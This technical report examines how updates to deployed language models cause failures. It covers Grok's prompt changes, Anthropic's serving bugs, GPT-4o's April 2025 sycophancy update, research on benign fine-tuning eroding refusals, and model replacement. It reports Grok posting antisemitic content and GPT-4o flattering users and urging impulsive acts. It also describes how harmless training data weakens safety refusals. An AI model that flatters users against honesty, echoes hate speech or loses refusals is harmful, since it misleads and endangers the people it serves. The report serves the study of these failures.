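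On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. This answer is a better candidate for a side effect. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the edit may have caused it, because the edit reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general and to question established data. The sources disagree on whether xAI confirmed a link. The link is also uncertain because the replies about South Africa had stopped the day before.

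The July incident began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated code that prepared Grok's input. The updated code added abandoned instructions to the prompt. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company switched the bot off on the afternoon of 8 July and later apologised, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

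Engineers at xAI tested the revived instructions in different combinations and blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which look harmless, instructed it to match the tone and context of the post and to reply like a human in an engaging way. But a bot that matches the tone of a thread full of hate speech will produce more hate speech. The company said the instructions had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused.

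According to xAI's full statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, the company normally tests a new model both alone and connected to the bot, including with simulated X users. Those tests did not prevent this failure. The company did not specify whether it had run them on the July update, which did not change the model and was not meant to change the prompt.

The old instructions were a latent fault that the update activated. Sculley and colleagues had warned about such abandoned code, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code had started to run again. Publishing the system prompt would not necessarily have helped xAI, because the program added the harmful lines afterwards. To catch a fault like this, a reviewer has to check the final text that reaches the model.

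Critics accepted that there had been an update but doubted that it fully explained the incident. Days earlier, Musk had announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted, which makes them hard to explain as an echo of users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* traces the incident to Musk's wish for a less politically correct chatbot, and points out that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* adds that xAI had removed this permission from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but the Grok 4 prompt included it.

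These criticisms are compatible with xAI's account. The update could have triggered the failure, while the model's training or the company's aims for it made the response so extreme. If another model had stayed polite when given the same three passages, that would show that xAI's model contributed. The company said it had checked its repair by re-running the threads that set off the worst replies, but it did not publish failure rates with and without the old instructions.

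### Errors and change control

The July update was a maintenance error in the ordinary sense, because nobody intended to bring the old instructions back. The May edit is harder to classify. Whoever made it presumably wanted to change Grok's political answers, and did. The failure was change-induced whatever the motive, but whether the edit was malicious, in the sense that Avižienis and colleagues use, depends on that person's aim, which xAI has not disclosed.

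It makes more sense to look for the mistake in xAI's *change control*, the rules and technical limits on who can change a live system and who must approve the changes. A company cannot stop every employee from wanting to make a bad edit, but it can prevent any one of them from releasing it to millions of users without approval. The same weakness would also have let a careless edit through, so the motive hardly matters here, and the remedy is to make the review impossible to skip.

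That argument assumes the reviewers would have rejected the edit. If a senior person at xAI had wanted it, a second employee might well have approved it, and the result would have been a bad policy rather than a failure of control. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the possibility is a reason to value published prompts, which let people outside the company object.

Publishing a system's prompt may not reveal every change that affects its answers. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. If both are true, something other than the prompt changed the answers, perhaps further training.

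### Faults in the serving software

Answers can also get worse when nobody has edited the prompt or the model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults in the company's serving software, not in the model's weights, that lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025.

The first was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests there, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too, so some people got repeated bad answers while others got none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during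 the incident.

Both changes were causes under the definition used earlier. No requests would have been misrouted without the first change, and the misrouted share would probably have stayed near 0.8% if the second had not been made. Undoing only the second would have removed about 95% of the misrouting in the worst hour but left the original fault in place.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

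The third fault had a longer history and came from a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before the software picks the next token, it narrows the choice to the most probable ones. On the TPU servers it did this with a fast, approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. Under some conditions, the bug made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token.

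In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the software and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause. They had fixed only a mismatch in numerical precision, and the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug. The shop employee who deletes an apparently pointless line about fridges makes the same kind of mistake, although the engineers did know one of the two things the workaround did.

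Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. On 9 September the company announced that it had resolved two issues. Three days later it added that the second had also affected the older model Opus 3.

The delay had several causes. In the commentary *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may not change the final score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change, because Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints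 to recent changes.

Users had already complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse. In a reply quoted by Willison, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said that the model file never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that he could see nowhere that "drift could happen". He may have been right at the time, but consistent behaviour depended on the software as much as on the file. By August 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three makes of chip, each with its own optimisations, and two of the three faults occurred only on one of these makes.

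InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically compare code's output with a known correct answer. A unit test suits the third fault better than a test of answer quality, because it checks the chosen tokens directly, before the model can recover from a wrong one. But it would have needed to run under realistic conditions, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

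## Fine-tuning and retraining a model already in use

Anthropic could repair all three serving faults without retraining Claude, because the model's weights had not changed. Fine-tuning does change the weights, and every answer depends on them. An engineer who trains a model to write better product descriptions is also adjusting the weights that make it refuse dangerous requests. This is the entanglement described earlier, but here the change lasts until someone reloads the old weights.

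### Why training for one purpose changes another

The most common kind of fine-tuning uses examples that pair a request with a good answer. For each example, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to that answer and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. In symbols, it minimises L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), where θ stands for the weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the request and answer in example i. The formula covers only these N examples, so if none of them contains a dangerous request, the training does not penalise the model for starting to answer such requests.

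A simplified example shows how fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. Suppose a model answers a request with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s+b)), where s is 3 for ordinary requests and −3 for dangerous ones, and b is a general willingness to answer. When b is 0, the model answers 95% of ordinary requests and 5% of dangerous ones. A kitchen-appliance shop then trains it on ordinary questions with helpful answers, which raises b to 2, and the model now answers 99% of ordinary requests and 27% of dangerous ones. The shop's own tests show the four-point gain on ordinary requests, but nobody sees the 22-point rise on dangerous ones unless they test for it. A real model has billions of weights and could learn the shop's answers in many other ways, so only measurement can show how large the side effect is.

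Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness. The model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, which reinforces anything the scores happen to favour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case. The company had used a reward for playful style to train its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

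Responses from ChatGPT's optional Nerdy personality made up 2.5% of its output but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more common again. Retiring the personality did not eliminate the tendency because it was in the weights and in text that OpenAI reused for training.

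### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025, when 500 million people used the service each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company updated the model every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update involved new training and often combined many small adjustments that staff had first tested separately.

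The update of 25 April combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

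Adjustments to a model's training can be harmless separately but harmful together, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the main training signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.66 to 0.58. If they have 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62. Two adjustments that each move 20% of the weight towards pleasing users would therefore pass separate tests, but together they would make training favour the flattering answer.

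OpenAI's standard tests of the new version generally looked good, and so did its *A/B test*, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, of the many candidate versions engineers had produced, one known internally as HH did best in this test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

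OpenAI's A/B trial was a poor check on flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn good ratings. A version that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore tend to score well. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

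Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a more precise warning than its own account suggests. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results with users, and later said this was the wrong call.

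OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block future releases even if the metrics looked good.

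In a short commentary, Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage and argued that the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That criticism is fair in hindsight, but OpenAI has not published how often its testers have similar doubts about versions that turn out to be fine, so it is hard to say how much weight their doubts deserved.

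### Update error or training fault

By this report's definition, the April failure was change-induced, because ChatGPT flattered people much less before the update. It is less obvious whether to call it an update error or a fault in how OpenAI trained its models, because that depends on which version one compares with HH.

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

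Suppose ChatGPT gave inappropriate flattery in 5% of answers before March, 15% after the March update and 40% after the April update. (OpenAI has not published such figures.) The April update added 25 percentage points, and rolling it back would remove them. The rate would still be 10 points higher than before March, because the rollback would not undo the March update. Two increases in a row look more like the result of a training method that repeatedly encouraged flattery than a mistake in one release.

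To help decide what to change in its training, OpenAI could train HH again without the user ratings and keep everything else the same. If the flattery disappeared, the ratings were necessary for it, but if only part of it disappeared, the other changes mattered too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams identified the heavy weight on exchanges that users liked as the cause, whereas OpenAI's account says that several changes may have contributed. The company has not published a test that separates the effects of these changes.

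The choice of comparison also affects how much harm to attribute to the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that the newspaper knew of almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine needed hospital treatment. The article describes a problem that lasted through the spring and summer of 2025, but HH was available for less than a week. Most of the harm, if ChatGPT caused it, probably came from other versions.

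### Harmless data and lost refusals

Deployers usually fine-tune on a much smaller scale, with a few hundred or a few thousand examples of their own. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this could weaken a model's refusals even when all the examples looked harmless. They trained two models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then had GPT-4 judge the models' replies to harmful requests. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Training Llama on Alpaca in larger or less stable steps generally weakened its refusals further.

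*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect from only 100 Alpaca examples, each used five times. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 6% to 75% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. This training adjusted all of each model's weights, which numbered about 8 billion or fewer. The researchers also tried *LoRA*, a very common method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA, 100 examples did not raise the share (2% for Llama and 5% for Qwen), but 5,000 examples raised Llama's to 45%.

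The broadest test so far is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight models with 8 to 32 billion weights, mostly with LoRA and 1,600 examples. In 84 of the versions (61%), the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The researchers chose the mix of data, so the 61% is not an estimate of how often fine-tuning projects go wrong.

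The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. In the LoRA runs on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in 21 cases out of 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the maths problems raised one model's rate by 23 to 35 points. Even with the same model and data, three training runs that differed only in their random choices typically ended up 5 points apart, and sometimes as much as 26. A deployer therefore has to test the model it plans to release, since a good result from an earlier run with the same data is only weak evidence.

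One possible reason for the difference between datasets is that general instructions teach a model to comply with whatever it reads. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Safety Offset Learning*. They found large losses when training taught a model to answer harmless requests it had tended to refuse. The model seemed to learn to refuse less in general. Its refusal rate on ordinary instructions hardly changed, going from 3.0% to 3.5%, so a deployer's everyday tests would probably have missed the problem.

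The researchers built their examples for the experiment, but a deployer could produce similar ones by accident. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses to explain how to sharpen a carving knife because the question mentions a blade. The shop collects 500 such refusals, writes a helpful answer to each and fine-tunes the model on them. This repair is sensible, but it is the kind of training that Wang, Hu and colleagues found risky. The shop should take particular care afterwards to test how the model responds to harmful requests.

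### What the model still knows

Fine-tuning seems to weaken refusals by uncovering a tendency that the model already had, which a replay alone could not show.

Cao and colleagues built a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model. They then applied it unchanged to each fine-tuned version. At the end of the user's request, the probe separated the two kinds as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of harmful requests. But slightly later, at the last position before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

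A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Guo and colleagues tested this more directly by copying activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same harmful request. Copying only the final layer's activity restored 97% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. The fine-tuned models could apparently still recognise a harmful request but were less likely to refuse it, much like the toy model whose general willingness had risen.

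How the loss develops during training is less clear. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples and measured how far the weights moved in the direction that deliberately harmful training would have taken them. At first the weights moved quickly, but a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A safety test early in this run would have been falsely reassuring. But in the runs that Cao and colleagues followed, about two-fifths of the damage occurred in the first eighth of the training, so safety does not always collapse late.

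### How far to trust the measurements

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) object that many of these experiments use arbitrary training settings and unreliable judges. Deployers train a model to do a job and keep the version that does it best, so the researchers fine-tuned four small models on tasks with checkable answers and measured accuracy as well as safety. To test safety, they asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four sources.

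Some of the replies counted as harmful were meaningless. Models trained on multiple-choice science questions learned to reply with a single letter, even when asked for dangerous instructions. Llama Guard, the model used as an automatic judge, classed many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter doesn't help anyone do something dangerous. For Qwen3-8B, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 7% to 36% after this training.

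Measured safety also depended on the test questions and the definition of safety. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. A model that explains why a request is dangerous without refusing it may count as compliant under one measure and safe under another. Safety often fell during the first one or two passes through the training data and then recovered, but nobody has established why. Accuracy was usually highest after the last pass, so the versions a deployer would choose were often about as safe as the original.

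Four studies fine-tuned the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, and three of them report the share of harmful requests that led to a harmful or compliant reply.

| Study | Training data | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 general instructions | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 general instructions | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 general instructions | LoRA | 6.2% | 44.8% |
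| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 general or coding instructions | LoRA | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 maths or medical questions | LoRA | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 7,473 maths problems | LoRA | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | 8,500 science questions | LoRA | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The starting figures differ because each group used its own questions and judge, but the results are fairly consistent. Fine-tuning on narrow tasks did little harm, while fine-tuning on general instructions did a lot if there were enough of them or if the training adjusted every weight.

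The fourth study fits less well. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned copy of Alpaca, and its average harm score on a common set of harmful requests barely changed, rising from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. With an average of 1.13, at most about 3% of the replies could have received the top score. The cleaning, the training settings or the scoring might explain the difference from the table, but no published experiment has compared them.

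The objection counts most against the 75% that Guo and colleagues report for Llama, because the training also damaged the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples it was 28%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and no sensible deployer would release such a model. Qwen2.5-7B is more worrying, since it lost most of its refusals after 100 examples while its exam score fell only from 74% to 70%. Llama is also more worrying after LoRA training on 5,000 examples, when it scored 65% on the exam and answered 45% of harmful requests.

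The objection is much weaker against Cao and colleagues. They counted incoherent replies and safe deflections separately from compliance, and their two judges agreed on 98.7% of the LoRA replies. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore cause a real loss of refusals, but a percentage from one experiment is a poor guide to what a particular deployer will see.

Nearly all of these models are also small by commercial standards. Cao and colleagues found a smaller loss in a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model than in its 8-billion-weight relative. After instruction training, the larger model answered 13% to 22% of harmful requests and the smaller one 23% to 34%. This hints that larger models are more robust, but it is one comparison within one family. The researchers also make no claims about models that reason before they answer, as the strongest models now do. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closely related to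 a leading commercial model in 2023 but is now long out of date.

Providers of the strongest models can also check requests and replies with separate content filters, which a customer's fine-tuning does not alter. The flattery and goblin cases show that training has side effects in large commercial models too, but not how easily it can make those models stop refusing harmful requests.

### Preserving old behaviour during fine-tuning

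The simplest remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 500 of them to the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 19.7%. That was still well above the original model's 5.5%, and adding 1,000 worked no better.

*Continual learning* is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that the field's usual methods aim to preserve task performance, not safety. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) address this by treating safety as the earlier task. They gave a basic version of Llama 2 safety training and then taught it school maths in several ways.

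After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 66% of harmful requests. Dark Experience Replay, the method the researchers recommend, reduced this to 0.5%. It stores a small set of harmful requests, here 250, along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the maths training, it adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to λ times the squared difference between the new scores and the stored ones, where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. Copying the scores preserves more than a list of refusals would, because they also show how likely the safe model was to choose each token.

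With the protection, the share of maths problems solved fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. In related runs whose training data included some harmful examples, the protected model also refused 14% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The shop's assistant could therefore again refuse to talk about carving knives.

The improvement from 66% to 0.5% probably overstates what a deployer would gain. Fine-tuning on maths problems did little harm to most of the released chat models in the other studies. The model that Alssum and colleagues used had received only 10,000 examples of safety training, so its refusals may have been unusually easy to lose.

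Another approach, SafeLoRA, adjusts the additional weights after training so that they interfere less with safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it made the Llama models safer in most cases but less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's science score, for example, fell from 74% to between 68% and 70%. With SafeLoRA, one Qwen model became safer and better at maths, while another became less safe and worse at science. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not compare SafeLoRA with replay.

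Repairing a damaged model can take very little data. Guo and colleagues trained their damaged models on just 10 examples of safe behaviour, and the share of harmful requests answered fell to zero. For models damaged in the larger runs, which used 5,000 examples, 50 safe examples were enough. This fits the evidence that the models could still recognise harmful requests. In one case, though, the repair lowered the score on a reading test by more than 10 points. A deployer would also have to repeat any repair or protection each time it fine-tuned a new base model.

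These methods protect only the behaviour that someone has chosen to protect. If OpenAI had replayed thousands of stored refusals during the April update, GPT-4o might have kept refusing all of those requests but still become sycophantic, telling users that the cereal cafe had potential.

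## Replacing one model with another

In a *model swap*, a company replaces the whole model behind an application with another version or a different model, rather than adjusting the existing model's weights as in fine-tuning. The prompts, settings and software around the model usually stay the same, even though engineers adjusted them to suit the old model.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. The *negative flip rate* is the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right, or P(new wrong | old right).

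Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's old model answers 80% of requests correctly, its replacement answers 85% correctly, and the flip rate is 6%. Out of 10,000 requests, the old model gets 8,000 right, and the new one gets 6% of those, or 480, wrong. The new model gets the other 7,520 right, plus 980 that the old model got wrong, for a total of 8,500. The five-point gain is a net improvement of 500 requests, made up of 980 improvements minus 480 losses.

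The two accuracy figures do not determine the flip rate. Any number of the new model's 1,500 errors could be on requests that the old model got right, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 18.75%. A large improvement leaves fewer errors that could be flips. This may partly explain why *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of updates to open models such as Llama and Phi, found more negative flips when the performance gain was small. In some updates the rate was above 60%.

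Some researchers divide by all inputs instead of only those the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the rate this way, which would make it 4.8% in the shop's case.

Flips do more harm when people have adapted to the old model. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a voice assistant that suddenly misunderstands a command its owner uses often. People tend to repeat the requests that work and give up on those that don't, so real traffic contains more of the requests the old model handles well.

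Suppose the shop's customers have learned what to ask the old model, which now gets 95% of their 10,000 requests right. If, as in the first example, the new model gets 6% of those 9,500 requests wrong (570) and 49% of the other 500 right (245), accuracy falls to about 92%. The replacement would therefore make the service worse for existing customers even though it improves the score on a neutral test.

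### Separating real losses from chance

A flip in a single run may be due to chance. A model with an 80% probability of answering each question correctly would show a flip rate of 20% when compared with itself.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent each of 900 test questions 50 times to each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions came from three benchmarks covering specialist knowledge, olympiad maths and instruction following. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points between models and the drop was statistically significant.

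Xu and Wu compared three pairs of models on three benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons. In six of them the average score rose, but answers to between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse. Where the average fell, answers to between 6.7% and 10.7% became reliably better. These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still gave inconsistent answers.

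A team that ran each question only once would have seen 175 answers change from right to wrong across the nine comparisons, but only 87 of these were on questions where performance had reliably worsened. It would have missed another 115 such questions.

Part of the loss was in the format of the answers. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower when scoring ignored small differences in layout. This loss matters most to deployers whose software reads the model's answers, as the shop's refund function does.

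### Predicting which answers will flip

If a deployer could tell which requests the new model was likely to handle worse, it could send those to the old model and the rest to the new one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this idea on six updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Sheng and Lu used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, maths problems and programming exercises. They treated the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger.

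In the other five updates, the flip rate was lowest (2.6%) for school maths after the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, and highest (55.2%) for a harder set of maths problems after the update from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3. Average accuracy rose in both cases.

A high flip rate does not always mean that a model has lost an ability. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, 25% to 29% of the right answers flipped to wrong, mostly on questions where the old model had low confidence. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses that the new model did not repeat.

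Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs of flips. They scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right, so guessing would score 50%. For MMLU-Pro, the best sign was low confidence (the new model gave its chosen answer a low probability), which scored 82% to 85%. Confidence was usually enough for school maths as well.

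A model can be confident in a fluent program that still fails a test. For code and harder maths, comparing the two models helped more often, for example by measuring how much more probability the new model assigned to its own answer than the old model did. Adding this measure to confidence raised the score on the harder maths from 68% to about 76% for the update to Qwen3, but it did not help with some other updates. No single sign was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped.

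These scores also depend on knowing which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, confidence scored only 59% to 63% on MMLU-Pro. This makes sense because a new model is also unsure about questions that both models get wrong, where switching back to the old model would not help.

Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model, in three cases:

- On school maths with Qwen2.5, a comparison of the two models caught 27% of the flips, but overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right. Confidence alone caught 40%.
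- On programming exercises with Llama 3.1, the comparison caught 31% of the flips, and the gains and losses cancelled out.
- On a different programming test with Gemma 2, the comparison caught 29% of the flips and accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

Only the Gemma case was a clear success. That test has 164 exercises, so 1.8 points is about three of them, and the researchers chose the warning sign after seeing the results. The comparison methods also need both models' internal probabilities, which many hosted services do not provide. A deployer also can't return to a model that its provider has switched off.

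### One prompt, several generations of model

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Search engineers use such grades to compare systems without paying people to read every result. A grade counted as right if it exactly matched a human assessor's.

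The researchers call a change from a right grade to a wrong one a regression. They describe some of their regression rates as shares of the old model's right grades, but the accuracy figures show that they are shares of all grades. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. If the 28% rate were a share of the old model's right grades, accuracy could have fallen by at most 17 points. The last column of the table gives approximate negative flip rates, converted from the published rates. The accuracy ranges cover two sets of queries, and all the figures are for the UMBRELA prompt, which asks for a grade directly.

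| Old model → new model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Newly wrong, share of all grades | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45–52% | 47–51% | 2.3% | about 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 47–59% | 54–62% | 5.7% | about 11% |
| Llama 3 8B → 3.1 8B | 23–24% | 36–41% | 6.7% | about 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3 8B | 58–59% | 43–49% | 22.6% | about 38% |
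| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 56–60% | 36–39% | 28.0% | about 48% |

The conversion makes the most difference for Llama. Llama 3 was right on fewer than a quarter of the passages, and its successor got more than a quarter of those wrong, although the regression rate across all passages was only 6.7%. With four possible grades, many of Llama 3's correct answers may have been luck.

The GPT result may have dropped so sharply simply because GPT-5 mini used the grading scale differently. Its grades correlated with the human ones only a little less than its predecessor's did (0.56 against 0.61 on one set of queries, and 0.54 against 0.55 on the other). It still tended to give better passages higher grades, so a revised prompt might recover much of the loss.

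The effect of changing models also depended on the prompt. A second method, EXAM, has the model rate how well a passage answers a list of questions and derives the grade from those ratings. With EXAM, the same change from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini made only 11.5% of grades newly wrong, and accuracy rose. But the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash made 11.5% of grades newly wrong with EXAM, compared with 4.8% with the direct prompt. A deployer therefore can't rely on another company's experience of the same model change unless the two use similar prompts.

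To find out why grades became worse, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the old and new explanations for thousands of regressions in the Gemini Flash family. With the direct prompt, the most common problem (31%) was that the newer model focused too narrowly on one keyword or detail. With EXAM, 18% of the regressions had sound reasoning followed by a grade that contradicted it. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

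### What happens when a provider retires a model

A deployer that is satisfied with its model may still have to replace it. Providers of hosted models regularly *retire* old ones, and after the shutdown date every request to the old model fails. The current policies differ a good deal:

- OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews.
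- Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models.
- Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch. From 12 months, only existing customers can keep using the model.

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what developers do with this notice. Kim searched the code-hosting site GitHub for *commits* (saved sets of changes to a program) whose descriptions mentioned a retired model along with words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, dated 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of these concerned models that had already shut down.

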